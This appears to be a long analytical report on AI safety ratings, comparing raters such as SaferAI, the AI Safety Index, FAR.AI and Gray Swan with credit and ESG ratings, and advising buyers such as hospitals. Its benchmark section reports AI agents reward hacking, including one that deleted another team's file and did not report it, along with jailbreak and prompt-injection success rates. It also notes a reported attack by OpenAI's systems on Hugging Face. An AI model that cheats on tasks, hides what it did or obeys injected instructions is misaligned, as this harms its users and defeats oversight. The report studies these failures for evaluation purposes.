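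The dangers of this became obvious when banks began to bundle home loans into complicated securities. A few large banks brought the agencies most of this business and could take it to a competitor if they disliked a grade. The agencies' models also badly underestimated the chance that house prices would fall nationwide. The commission that Congress set up to investigate the crisis found that Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A in 2006. Conflicts of interest can't explain all of those downgrades, since an honest agency with the same models would have made many of the same mistakes.

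In 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act required federal regulators to remove references to credit ratings from their rules. It also created an office within the SEC to examine the rating agencies every year. Congress considered a board that would choose the agency for each complicated security, so that banks could no longer shop around. The SEC studied the idea but never adopted it, and issuers still pay for their own ratings.

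### Why rated companies still pay, and when investors would learn more

Chaigneau and Sahuguet (2026), in *The Design and Business Models of Financial Ratings*, offer an explanation for why issuer-pays has survived its scandals. In their model, a company's output is the sum of two things:

output = the insider's effort + the company's underlying type

The insider, such as a founder, may have to sell his shares before anyone sees the company's output. The rater gets one signal about the insider's effort and another about the company's type, decides how to combine them into a rating, and sells it either to investors or to the company.

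Investors want to make money by trading. They can already work out how hard the insider is likely to try, so they pay for a rating based entirely on what they don't know, the company's type. The insider wants a rating that reflects his effort, because that would raise the price at which he sells. The rater must still include some information about the company's type, or investors would ignore the rating and it wouldn't move the price.

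In this model, the rating that best informs investors gives the insider the least reason to work. If the company's prospects are uncertain enough, a rating that the company pays for can make him work as hard as he would if he could not sell early. Chaigneau and Sahuguet expect raters to sell ratings to investors when shares are easy to trade, insiders plan to stay for a long time, or insiders own little of the company.

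Shares in large listed AI companies are easy to trade, so a commercial rater would probably sell its ratings to investors. It would then tell them how exposed each company was to lawsuits or new rules, and might do little to reward better safeguards. Chaigneau and Sahuguet see this in ESG ratings, where the big providers say they measure a company's exposure to sustainability risks. Their argument for having the rated companies pay instead is about motivation, though, and a rater paid that way would still be tempted to sell good grades.

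Azarmsa and Shapiro study ESG ratings, most of which investors buy. They warn against comparing ESG ratings with credit ratings, which try to measure only the chance of default. Large investors usually buy several ESG ratings and use the scores for each category instead of the overall grade. In Azarmsa and Shapiro's model, investors learn most when each rater specialises in one category. But if investors want good news in every category before they invest, the raters all cover every category and duplicate each other's work. In these terms, SaferAI is a specialist and the Future of Life Institute is a generalist. The institute's grades for safety frameworks draw on SaferAI's evidence, so an investor who reads both should pay most attention to the institute's grades in its other five domains.

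### Which AI risks investors have a reason to price

In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst lists what a badly behaved AI agent could cost shareholders: legal liability, tighter regulation, higher security costs, slower deployment and lost trust among business customers. All of these reduce profits, so investors have a selfish reason to worry about them. Harm to anyone else affects the share price only if it leads to one of these losses for the company. *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) likewise notes that private returns leave out the costs that fall on outsiders.

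The gap could be large. Suppose a developer is worth $1 trillion and has a 1% chance each year of causing a disaster that does $5 trillion of damage. If the victims can't sue, the company might lose a fifth of its value as customers leave and regulators react.

- Expected damage to everyone: 1% × $5 trillion = $50 billion a year
- Expected loss to shareholders without liability: 1% × $200 billion = $2 billion a year
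- Expected loss to shareholders with full liability: 1% × $1 trillion = $10 billion a year

Liability makes the disaster five times as important to shareholders, but it covers only a fifth of the damage because shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth. Compulsory insurance could cover some of the rest.

Liability gave BP's shareholders a strong financial reason to care about safety on its rigs, even if few of them had looked into it before the 2010 oil spill. Most of the people the spill harmed had no stake in BP, but the company could be sued and fined, and the spill eventually cost it about $65 billion.

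Index funds complicate this argument because a fund that owns shares in every large company would suffer from an AI disaster through its other holdings, even if the developer paid nothing. Sparwasser Soroka and Abrams, who work for the PRI network, therefore call AI governance a system-level issue that goes beyond the risk to any one portfolio. They also note that investors were largely absent from the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance. But a fund that pressed developers to slow down would bear the cost of the campaign while every other fund shared the benefit, and its clients might prefer the profits from faster releases. An index fund also has no financial reason to count deaths that don't affect the companies it owns.

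Fines are easier to estimate. At Anthropic's third-quarter revenue rate, the EU's maximum fine of 3% of annual turnover would be about $2 billion, while California's $1 million fine for a violation would equal roughly eight minutes of revenue. An investor who uses SaferAI's scores purely for financial reasons should therefore start with the criteria that overlap with the EU's Code of Practice.

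## How businesses that deploy AI models can use ratings

A deployer has a more direct stake in a developer's model than most investors do. When a bank's chatbot gives a customer bad advice, the customer complains to the bank. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that the chatbot on its website was responsible for its own actions, and ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom the chatbot had misled about fares.

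Before buying a model, a deployer wants to know whether it will harm customers or expose the business to liability, and whether the supplier will handle an incident well. A company rating helps very little in judging how the model will behave. Even the AI Safety Index, which counts some benchmark results, gives as much weight to existential safety, which has no bearing on whether a chatbot misquotes a mortgage rate. eWeek considers the Index more useful for judging how a supplier is governed than for ranking products.

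An AI company's governance matters when something goes wrong. A rating can help a deployer find out whether someone at the company is responsible for risk, whether anyone audits that person's work and whether the company explains its policy changes. A company with these practices will probably respond better to an incident, though that is a guess based mostly on documents.

### A hospital buys a model

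Suppose a hospital wants an assistant that reads patients' messages, looks up their records and drafts replies for nurses to approve.

A hospital choosing an AI product starts with a shortlist of products that meet its needs on price, accuracy and privacy. Hospitals often buy such products from a software company that has built on another developer's model, so the hospital must ask which developer's model the product uses. The two main ratings together cover only sixteen developers, and the software company is unlikely to be one of them. If the model's developer has a poor grade, the hospital should ask harder questions, but it shouldn't drop the product for that reason alone, because the grade may partly reflect something that doesn't affect patients, such as the developer's failure to answer a survey.

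The hospital can then base its questions on the criteria where companies scored worst. A buyer can turn most of the improvements that Stelling and colleagues suggest into questions.

| Weak point in SaferAI's ratings | What the hospital could ask |
|---|---|
| All twelve companies scored zero on promising not to interfere with outside evaluators | Who tested this version of the model, and can we read the full report? |
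| Seven scored zero on internal audit | Who checks that your safeguards are working, and whom does that person answer to? |
| None scored above 50% on stopping work | What would make you withdraw this model, and how much notice would we get? |
| None scored above 10% on finding unknown risks | If you discover a new kind of failure after we sign, when will you tell us? |
| Google DeepMind stopped naming its safety councils and didn't explain why | Which safety commitments have you changed in the past year, and why? |

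eWeek also advises buyers to ask for current test results, incident-response procedures and details of how the supplier monitors a model after release.

Next, the hospital tries to get the useful answers into the contract, because a developer can rewrite its safety framework whenever it likes, but a customer can sue if it breaks a contract. The hospital might ask for notice of any serious incident within 48 hours, 60 days' warning before the developer replaces the model, and a clear rule on who pays if a patient is harmed. One hospital has little bargaining power against a large developer and may have to accept standard terms. A group of hospitals buying together would have a better chance of getting these terms.

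The hospital also needs its own tests, on its own kind of messages and with its records system connected. Suppose it tries 500 messages and finds no dangerous drafts. If the true rate of dangerous drafts is p, the chance of seeing none is:

(1 − p)^500

This falls to 5% when p is about 0.6%, so the hospital can be 95% confident only that the rate is below 0.6%. At 2,000 messages a week, that could still mean twelve dangerous drafts a week for the nurses to catch. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000, the hospital would need about 30,000 messages without a failure. Few hospitals could check that many, so they should look at outside tests as well.

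After the launch, staff record errors and repeat the 500 messages whenever the developer changes the model. They can also check each new edition of the developer's rating. A company rating has an advantage here over a test of one model, because the contract may outlast the model. For example, FAR.AI, a research non-profit, tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in July 2026, and by December the safety company Gray Swan was publishing results for Fable 5.2.

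### Grading models instead of companies

The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that promotes security in cloud computing and AI, has taken the supplier's record out of its grades. It launched RiskRubric in September 2025 to give AI models a score out of 100 and a grade from A to F. The supplier's reputation originally counted for 5% of the score. Catteddu (2026) explains in *RiskRubric Updates* that this mixed up a supplier's track record with its model's behaviour. The Alliance decided to replace it with "excessive agency", which measures whether a system stays within the limits of its task and counts for 16%. It also planned to grade AI agents, which can act by themselves, because a test of the model alone misses the tools and memory around it.

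Dropping reputation makes each RiskRubric grade easier to interpret. But the supplier's record still matters, and buyers will have to look elsewhere to judge how the supplier would handle an incident.

Buyers can't rely on developers to publish results that allow models to be compared. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that developers of the most advanced models rarely report their models' results on responsible-AI benchmarks. Outside testers have tried to fill this gap. One ranking, described in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66*, averages six tests of high-risk behaviour into one score from 0 to 100. Three newer schemes appeared in the second half of 2026.

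### What the three new schemes measure

FAR.AI launched its AI Security Leaderboard in July. The leaderboard estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, a reusable way of getting past a model's safeguards. A higher estimate means the model is better protected. To count as universal, a jailbreak must work on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in an area such as biological weapons or cyberattacks.

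FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports the first results, which cover four models. The testers found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000. They jailbroke Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300. For $58, they jailbroke xAI's Grok 4.5 in every area they tested. FAR.AI warns that these figures assume a low-effort attacker using FAR.AI's own tools, so a skilled attacker could find many more weaknesses.

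FAR.AI also published a minimum standard, a list of attacks that any advanced model should withstand. It calls only for defences that at least one developer already uses. SaferAI's peer ceiling is based on the same idea, but FAR.AI can check whether the defences work.

The Leaderboard matters more to governments than to the hospital. Someone who wants help with a weapon can use the model with the weakest safeguards, regardless of which model the hospital buys, and the hospital's assistant only drafts replies for nurses. A bank has more reason to consider the Leaderboard if its chatbot is open to the public.

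Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, published its Safety Index on 1 December. The company's *Toward a safer future* (2026) describes five sets of tests, one of which checks whether a model still refuses harmful requests when users try common tricks. The score combines the share of harmful requests that a model refuses with the share of harmless ones that it answers, so that a model can't come first by refusing everything. Refusing harmful requests counts for more than answering harmless ones.

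For example, suppose refusals count twice as much as answers (an invented weight) and the score is a simple average.

- Model A refuses 98% of harmful requests and answers 70% of harmless ones: (2 × 98 + 70) ÷ 3 = 88.7
- Model B refuses 90% and answers 95%: (2 × 90 + 95) ÷ 3 = 91.7

Model B scores higher even though it helps with more harmful requests. A hospital might well prefer it, because a nurse who asks what dose of a painkiller is dangerous needs an answer. But a buyer worried about the worst requests should look at the two percentages separately.

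The Safety Index starts with harms that almost everyone condemns. It leaves out bias, manipulation and data privacy for now, because the right response to them depends more on judgement or context. This makes the index less useful to a bank that uses AI to assess loans, which is much more likely to be sued over bias or privacy than over chemical weapons.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which also appeared on 1 December, is the broadest of the three, with 17 benchmarks and separate reports on 78 models. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that they don't end up in developers' training data.

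Its most widely reported benchmark measures reward hacking, in which an AI agent cheats to complete a task. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that had to free up space in shared storage. The agent deleted a large file that another team was using and finished without reporting the deletion. Gray Swan ran agents through 25 such scenarios, with five attempts at each variant.

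| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated | Developer's grade in the July 2026 AI Safety Index |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | C |
| Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | C+ |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | C+ |
| Google Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | C |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% | C+ |
| Google Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | C |
| xAI Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | F |
| Google Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | C |

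These results support the view that buyers need grades for individual models. Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so the company's C grade is almost no help to a bank that wants an agent to reconcile its accounts overnight. Small differences between models' scores matter less than the table suggests. The margin of error for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, and Gemini 4 Neon's 8.0% is just above it.

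The order is different on a benchmark of indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model will read. Attackers succeeded within 15 attempts in 2.3% of cases against Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 64.7% against Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and 94.3% against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report. Prompt injection should worry the hospital more than cheating does, because anyone can send the hospital a message, and its assistant reads every message while connected to patients' records.

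Buyers also need to check how many attempts a score allows. GPT-6.2 Astra's 1.4% on the chemical weapons benchmark is the chance that a single attempt gets past its safeguards. Gemini 4 Argon's 2.3% is for 15 attempts. If each attempt were independent, that would be only about 0.15% per attempt:

1 − (1 − 0.023)^(1/15) = 0.0015

A deployer should therefore pick the two or three tests closest to its own use and ignore the overall ranking. Even then, the tests cover the developer's model, not the hospital's finished assistant, which may have extra filters, or extra tools that an attacker could misuse.

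### How independent the testers are

All three testers have ties to the industry they rank. FAR.AI calls its Leaderboard independent, but says on its model evaluation page that its work has helped developers improve their safeguards before and after release. It also leads a consortium that is building tests for the EU's AI Office. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists both FAR.AI and Gray Swan among the outsiders who tested a developer's model before release. In its launch announcement, FAR.AI doesn't disclose whether any of the companies it ranks pay it.

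Artificial Analysis drew up its list of business risks with Nvidia and Microsoft, with support from other model developers, including Naver and AI21. These partners also identified the harms of most concern, which the Safety Index then tested. Gray Swan is also a partner, so the two December schemes aren't entirely separate.

Gray Swan has the closest ties to developers. It pays for its public tests itself and has a written conflict-of-interest policy, but it also sells private tests to developers, as Faisal reports. Gray Swan's *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* advertises this service, and its *Stay Ahead of AI Threats* lists nine safety reports on Claude models that the company's research informed. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind helped sponsor an earlier contest in which Gray Swan paid people to attack AI agents. Gray Swan's co-founder Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's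 board in 2024. OpenAI's models took the first four places in the cheating test.

The results don't appear to favour Gray Swan's business partners. Nvidia is working with Gray Swan on 12 more benchmarks, yet its model did worst on prompt injection. Google was one of the contest's sponsors, yet its model cheated most. A developer that buys private tests from Gray Swan may still gain a subtler advantage, because it can practise on attacks similar to those in the public tests. Gray Swan could help buyers of AI models judge this by listing its clients next to their scores.

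### Mistral's objection and open-weight models

Mistral complains that company ratings penalise developers who release their models' weights. It bases this on its customers' freedom to "build in the specific safety controls their context requires", as it told Axios. It also argues that it is dangerous for a few companies to decide privately what is safe for everyone, and that outsiders can scrutinise open models.

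Some deployers would benefit from running an open-weight model on their own servers. A bank that does this decides when to change versions, so its test results stay valid until it switches. It can also keep customers' data in-house. But the deployer then takes over part of the developer's safety work, and many hospitals don't have the staff for that.

A business that hosts an open-weight model needs to know how the model behaves before it adds any controls. Kolter told TechCrunch that anyone who hosts such a model wants to know it is reasonably well behaved by default. Artificial Analysis accordingly tests open-weight models without separate safety filters, while it tests closed models through the developer's own service. This is fair to a business that plans to add no controls, but it understates how safe an open model could be if the business added careful safeguards.

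Open-weight models have done badly in these tests. The four in Gray Swan's cheating test cheated in 16.6% to 44.1% of runs, although two closed models, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, did worse. Open models were also much weaker than closed ones against prompt injection. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports the same concern.

The main reply to Mistral is that a developer can't recall weights once people have downloaded them. F5's *Capability is closing the open-closed gap, security is not* argues that only a closed model can truly be withdrawn or repaired after release. F5 sells security products, but the point is sound. It is a stronger argument about danger to the public than about the bank's own risk, because the bank can switch off its copy or install a corrected version, while a criminal can keep using the flawed one. Still,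 the developer of a closed model can fix a flaw for all its customers at once, whereas a bank using an open model would have to learn of the flaw and repair its own copy.

Raters could handle this better in a company rating by checking what an open-weight developer gives its customers, such as test results for the model on its own, recommended filters and quick warnings about new flaws. Mistral would then get credit for helping its customers, but not for work it leaves to them.

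### What buyers learned from cybersecurity ratings

Businesses have used ratings of their suppliers' cybersecurity for more than a decade. Like AI raters, companies such as Bitsight and SecurityScorecard assess suppliers mostly from the outside. They scan the parts of a supplier's network visible from the internet and turn the results into a score. A bank with thousands of suppliers can use the scores to decide which to examine first.

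Customers of cyber risk rating companies now want more than a score. Forrester, a firm that reviews business technology, predicts in *Cyber Risk Ratings Fade Out; Actionable Intelligence Takes The Spotlight* (2026) that the ratings' influence will gradually diminish. In 2021, its analyst concluded that the market wasn't ready for large businesses, because the ratings supplied plenty of data but didn't help customers act on it. In 2026, customers and rating companies told the analyst that they were focusing less on the ratings and more on how the data could reduce risk. Customers used the products heavily to manage suppliers and much less to monitor their own networks.

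This is one firm's review, and Forrester sells advice on the subject, but the lesson fits AI ratings well. A buyer that knows what a developer's framework leaves out can ask the developer to add it, but it can't do much with an overall score of 20%. The overall score is also less useful in AI because there are so few developers. A bank can't read a detailed report on each of its thousands of suppliers, but it can easily read SaferAI's comments on the three developers on its shortlist.

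Raters have offered more advice on using their grades than evidence that buyers follow it. Catteddu writes that RiskRubric's first year showed that its grades were useful in procurement, but gives no figures on purchases. A tender that required a minimum grade would be better evidence, as would a developer losing customers after a bad grade. Lost customers could still be hard to interpret, because the models that do well on safety tests are often also among the most capable, so the customers may have left for a more capable model rather than a better grade.

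Public bodies could give developers a clearer incentive to fix problems. FAR.AI suggests that governments buy only models that meet its minimum standard, so a developer that failed would lose public contracts until it fixed the problem. A government could test whether a model meets that standard, but it couldn't test a general demand for "good risk management". A hospital would still need to ask its own questions and set its own contract terms, because a model can pass FAR.AI's test and get a patient's dose wrong.

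## The case that ratings measure documents and not safety

Regulators, investors and hospitals that use a company rating assume that a better grade means a safer company. Sceptics doubt this because raters mostly see what companies write about themselves. Much of the best evidence for the sceptics' view comes from the raters' own publications.

### Broken promises

In July 2025, xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, breaking its promise to share evaluation results. SaferAI's ratings that month gave xAI some surprisingly high scores for governance. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) lists the scores for five companies. xAI scored 75% for naming who is responsible for each risk, compared with 25% for Anthropic, 10% each for OpenAI and Meta, and zero for Google DeepMind. xAI's overall governance score was 23%, higher than Google DeepMind's (16%) and Meta's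 (15%).

xAI's draft framework also contained specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Grok 4 exceeded the ones for cyberattacks, according to Stelling and colleagues, and xAI left the thresholds out of the final version in August.

SaferAI lowered several of xAI's scores after the August rewrite because the company had replaced firm promises with "may". Its score for handling incidents, for example, fell from 75% to 50%. The missing model card didn't affect xAI's scores, because SaferAI scores only frameworks. A company therefore loses marks if it deletes a promise it doesn't intend to keep, but can keep its score if it leaves the promise in its framework and quietly breaks it.

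In SaferAI's defence, it gave xAI a low overall score of 16%, and xAI's 5% for risk treatment was the lowest of the twelve companies. Stelling and colleagues also discuss the Grok 4 case themselves, and hope that fines like California's will bring companies' practice closer to their promises.

The AI Safety Index deals with such cases better because its reviewers can consider what a company has done. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) gave xAI an F for risk assessment, the domain that covers companies' tests of their models. A year later the reviewers found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team. But the Future of Life Institute admits that it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume that their official reports are true.

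### Good practice that stays private

A rater can also score a careful company too low because it publishes little. Microsoft and Amazon have long experience of corporate governance but scored well below Anthropic on it. Stelling and colleagues suggest that such companies may not have prioritized applying this experience in their frameworks or describing it there.

SaferAI replies that it chose practices that companies ought to make public. Detailed promises may expose a company to lawsuits, but Stelling and colleagues regard that risk as part of being accountable. Outsiders have no good reason to trust that anyone at a company can stop a release if the company won't say who can.

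This is a good answer if the aim is to measure accountability. It is less useful to a regulator who wants to know which company is more likely to cause a disaster, because a company might disclose little for good or bad reasons. The Future of Life Institute concedes that it also has difficulty telling poor transparency from poor practice.

### Processes that exist but may not work

SaferAI scores whether a company describes a process, not whether the process is any good. For example, Anthropic scored 75% for external audit because it promised an outside review about once a year. The review would cover only "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so the reviewers could confirm that Anthropic had followed its procedures without finding out whether those procedures made anyone safer.

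The scores for risk culture are even easier to question. xAI got 58%, close behind Anthropic's 63% and far ahead of OpenAI's 15%. xAI earned some of its marks by writing that it "seriously considers safety and security while developing and advancing AI models", which any company could write.

The Index's reviewers can judge quality. They praised the breadth of OpenAI's tests but noted that outside testers had finished only after OpenAI's own staff had been using the model widely for some time. A checklist that records only whether outsiders tested the model would not show this timing.

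A company can also follow its own rules and still contribute to harm. Anthropic came first in the same edition of the Index in which reviewers criticised it over a reported link between its technology and a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that reportedly killed around 120 children. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he didn't know how the system had been used, but that the use didn't break the company's rules because a human made the final decision. Krishan (2026) reports in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* that Sabina Nong, who led the evidence-gathering for the Index, sees this as a flaw in the rules, which restrict kinds of use and not outcomes.

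Defenders of ratings can answer that a company with no plan for withdrawing a dangerous model will probably withdraw it badly, so it makes sense to check first that a plan exists. To judge whether the plan would work, raters would need internal documents and data on how well the safeguards perform.

But higher scores will make people safer only if better frameworks go with lower risk, which still needs testing. If they do, Stelling and colleagues say, a typical company could become substantially safer by adopting the best provisions of its competitors. They suggest that later research could compare companies' commitments with their practice through case studies and interviews. Until someone does this, nobody knows whether a company that scores 34% is safer than one that scores 18%, or by how much.

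### Cheap points

A company can raise its SaferAI score by rewriting a document, and the weights show which sentences would pay best. All twelve companies scored zero on promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings. That promise is 15% of a group of criteria that makes up 10% of half of one dimension, and each dimension is a quarter of the total. Full marks for it would therefore add:

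25% × 50% × 10% × 15% = 0.19 percentage points

SaferAI also scores "tone from the top", meaning how clearly a company's leaders commit themselves to managing risk. This is a third of the marks for culture, which is 10% of governance:

25% × 10% × 33% = 0.83 percentage points

An earnest statement from the chief executive can receive more than four times as much credit as a promise to let evaluators publish their findings, even though a developer could write the statement in an hour and keeping the promise might mean accepting an embarrassing report.

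SaferAI can reply that such tricks raise a score only a little. To score much higher, a company also has to describe measures such as a board committee on risk, which is worth up to 2.5 points, and journalists or employees could easily expose a company that invented one. Promises also have to be firm to score well, which may make them legally enforceable. These obstacles make gaming harder, but only if someone checks. Stelling and colleagues also accept that public ratings may encourage companies to make strong commitments mainly for their reputation.

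### Is Meta ahead of Google DeepMind?

If ratings measured safety well, different raters should put companies in roughly the same order. SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute both put Anthropic first and OpenAI second, but raters disagree about the companies below them. SaferAI gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while AI Lab Watch, the one-person scorecard, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. In the institute's summer 2025 Index, Google DeepMind scored 1.76, xAI 1.23 and Meta 1.06, so Meta came last of the three, whereas SaferAI put it first among them.

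Much of the difference comes from what each rater looks at. Stein-Perlman (2025), who runs AI Lab Watch, scores what companies do. One of his categories is planning for the possibility that dangerous capabilities arrive soon and safety turns out to be hard. Google DeepMind got 26% for this, and Meta and OpenAI got zero. SaferAI, however, ranks OpenAI first for identifying risks. SaferAI also gave Meta credit for writing out disaster scenarios and explaining how it would monitor released models, and marked Google DeepMind down for hedging.

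Stelling and colleagues say the ratings complement each other because they measure different things. That is a fair explanation, but it also means none of them measures safety in general. Readers who see Meta rated slightly ahead of Google DeepMind need to know that the rating compares two documents.

The order also depends on the weights. In the July 2025 scores that the Future of Life Institute published, Meta led Anthropic on risk identification by 33% to 28%. Known risks counted for 40%, unknown risks for 20% and risk modelling for 40%. Suppose SaferAI had used 60%, 20% and 20% instead:

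Anthropic: (0.6 × 30) + (0.2 × 0) + (0.2 × 41) = 26.2, or 26%

Meta: (0.6 × 13) + (0.2 × 0) + (0.2 × 69) = 21.6, or 22%

Meta's lead of about four points becomes a deficit of about five, although neither company's documents have changed. With unknown risks still weighted at 20%, the two companies score the same when known risks are weighted at about 50%. SaferAI set the weights according to its own view of what matters most, and a reasonable expert could easily have chosen 50% for known risks.

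With this change, Anthropic would keep its overall lead over Meta, which is 13 points in SaferAI's later scores, but Google DeepMind would overtake Meta. In those scores, Meta has 18% for known risks and 41% for risk modelling, while Google DeepMind has 43% and 13%. The new weights would lower Meta's overall score to about 20% and raise Google DeepMind's to about 22%.

Scores can also change when the weights stay the same. Meta's score for risk modelling fell from 69% to 41% between the two sets of scores, and Anthropic's fell from 41% to 29%. Stelling and colleagues mention only xAI and Google DeepMind updating their frameworks during the study, so SaferAI probably became stricter about similar text. Meta's fall in risk modelling lowered its overall score by about 2.8 points, nearly three times its lead over Google DeepMind.

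The later study's main text gives xAI 25% for naming who is responsible for each risk, while its full table of results gives 75%. The discrepancy may be left over from an earlier draft, and it changes xAI's overall score by less than one point. But the two scores span most of the range between "partially addressed" and "addressed excellently".

A commenter on Stein-Perlman's *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* called it silly to base percentages on guesswork, and asked what 100% or 37% meant. SaferAI can answer that question better than most raters because it defines each step of its scale and publishes its reasoning. Anyone who disagrees with a score can change it and recalculate the total. Still, a gap of one or two points between companies' scores is too small to mean anything.

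### What the disagreement between ESG raters shows

ESG raters often disagree about the same company too. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six raters' scores for the same 924 companies. A correlation of 1 would mean that two raters agreed perfectly about which companies were better and by how much, and zero would mean that their scores were unrelated. The correlations between pairs of raters ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54, compared with 0.99 for credit ratings.

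Credit rating agencies agree closely partly because they all predict whether a borrower will fail to repay. ESG raters first have to decide what good conduct is. AI raters have to do the same, and they can't settle the question by waiting to see which companies cause a catastrophe.

To find out why the ESG raters disagreed, Berg and colleagues sorted the raters' 709 indicators into 64 categories, such as labour practices. They then estimated how much each category counted towards each rater's overall score and divided the disagreement into three parts.

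- Measurement, 56%: raters judge the same thing by different evidence. One may judge labour practices by staff turnover and another by the number of court cases.
- Scope, 38%: one rater includes something, such as lobbying, that another leaves out.
- Weight, 6%: raters disagree about how much each category should count.

All three kinds of disagreement occur in AI ratings. SaferAI and AI Lab Watch differ over Meta largely because of scope. The drop in Meta's risk modelling score looks like a measurement problem, though it occurred within a single rater's scores. Weights mattered in the example above because the companies were so close, but if AI ratings resemble ESG ratings, weights are usually the smallest source of disagreement, and raters who agreed on them could still disagree about most companies.

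Five companies appear in both main AI ratings, so the two can be roughly compared. The correlation between SaferAI's overall scores and those in the July 2026 Index is about 0.87, higher than for any pair of ESG raters. That is encouraging, but five companies are too few to prove much, and the correlation is high largely because Anthropic and OpenAI are well ahead in both ratings.

ESG raters agreed least about governance, where the average correlation between their ratings was 0.30, compared with 0.53 for environmental conduct. AI raters could have the same problem. SaferAI sees governance as the area with the most practices that AI companies could copy from older industries, but even well-established practices can be hard to judge from outside.

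Berg and colleagues also found that a company with a high score in one category tended to get high scores from the same rater in the others. This "rater effect" explained 15% of the variation in category scores. Anthropic leads five of the Index's six domains, which could mean that it is better in most areas or that reviewers already think well of it. Some results suggest that the reviewers don't just repeat a general impression, since OpenAI came first in risk assessment and Alibaba Cloud got a C- for current harms despite failing two other domains.

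Ratings are easier to ignore when raters disagree. Companies also get mixed signals about what to improve, and Berg and colleagues warn that managers may work towards one rater's criteria and neglect everything else. A single official standard would remove the mixed signals, but in a later article Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) oppose one for ESG ratings. They argue that it would lock in an imperfect measure, make that measure easier for companies to manipulate and discourage research on better ones. They also find that existing scores, though noisy, contain useful information. For AI, too, several imperfect ratings are probably better than one, because a company can't satisfy all of them by editing the same document.

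### The raters' own interests

The Future of Life Institute, which rates AI companies, is also an NGO that "campaigns against the dangers of AI", according to AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reports that the institute organised a statement on superintelligence, and the institute scores companies on whether they endorse it. Answering the institute's survey also counts towards a company's grade.

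There is a reasonable case for counting the survey, because the answers give the public information that companies hadn't released. The endorsement is harder to defend as a measure of how a company manages risk. If reviewers weighted all ten information-sharing indicators equally, moving from an F to an A on one of them would raise the overall score by 4 ÷ 10 ÷ 6, or about 0.07. That is small, but it is more than the 0.02 by which OpenAI missed a C+.

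Low grades also support the institute's argument for new laws. Its chair, Max Tegmark, told Krishan that voluntary commitments "were never going to be enough". The institute's main safeguard is using outside experts as graders, and it says it chose them for expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. But experts without financial conflicts can still share an outlook. Axios points out that several of the seven graders, including Stuart Russell, David Krueger and Tegan Maharaj, have significant concerns about advanced AI.

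The institute's outlook seems to lower the grades more than it changes the ranking. Averaging the letter grades in the five domains other than existential safety, the one closest to the institute's own concerns, would raise Anthropic's score to about 2.9 (a B-) and OpenAI's to about 2.4 (a C+). The nine companies would stay in the same order, except that Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which are only 0.01 apart, might swap places. Leaving out information sharing instead, the domain with both disputed indicators, gives the same order with the same possible exception. However, the reviewers' opinions could also influence their grades in the other domains.

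SaferAI has a more specific conflict of interest, because it contributed to G42's framework and then scored it. SaferAI disclosed this but didn't explain what it contributed or whether G42 paid. If G42 did pay, the arrangement would partly resemble the issuer-pays model of the credit rating agencies.

G42's marks also affect the peer ceiling, which combines the best provisions of all twelve companies. G42 got 90% for its management committee on risk, where the next best company got 25%, and 90% for external audit, where the next best got 75%. These two leads add only about 1.4 points to the ceiling of 51%. The bigger problem is that SaferAI treats the best provisions as evidence that other companies could adopt them, and it may have helped to write G42's provisions on these two criteria.

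The raters also depend on one another. Besides using SaferAI's evidence for its safety frameworks domain, the Index draws on AI Lab Watch's record of companies' safety research for its existential safety domain. How much this weakens their agreement as confirmation depends on how far the raters make the same mistakes. Suppose two ratings have errors of the same typical size, and r is the correlation between those errors. Averaging the ratings multiplies the typical error by:

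√((1 + r) ÷ 2)

If the errors are independent, r is zero and the typical error shrinks by 29%. If the raters share so much evidence that r is 0.8 (an invented figure), it shrinks by only 5%. For the AI raters, r is probably between these values, because the Index's reviewers do their own grading and four of its six domains don't rely on either of the other two ratings. An official should count agreement among SaferAI, AI Lab Watch and the Index about a company as more than one opinion but fewer than three.

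## The case for verification from inside the company

Raters can't see a company's training runs or internal test results, so some evaluators want to work inside the company. In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to allow this. OpenAI's Sam Altman made his promise after details emerged of an attack by OpenAI's AI systems on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

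### What outsiders miss

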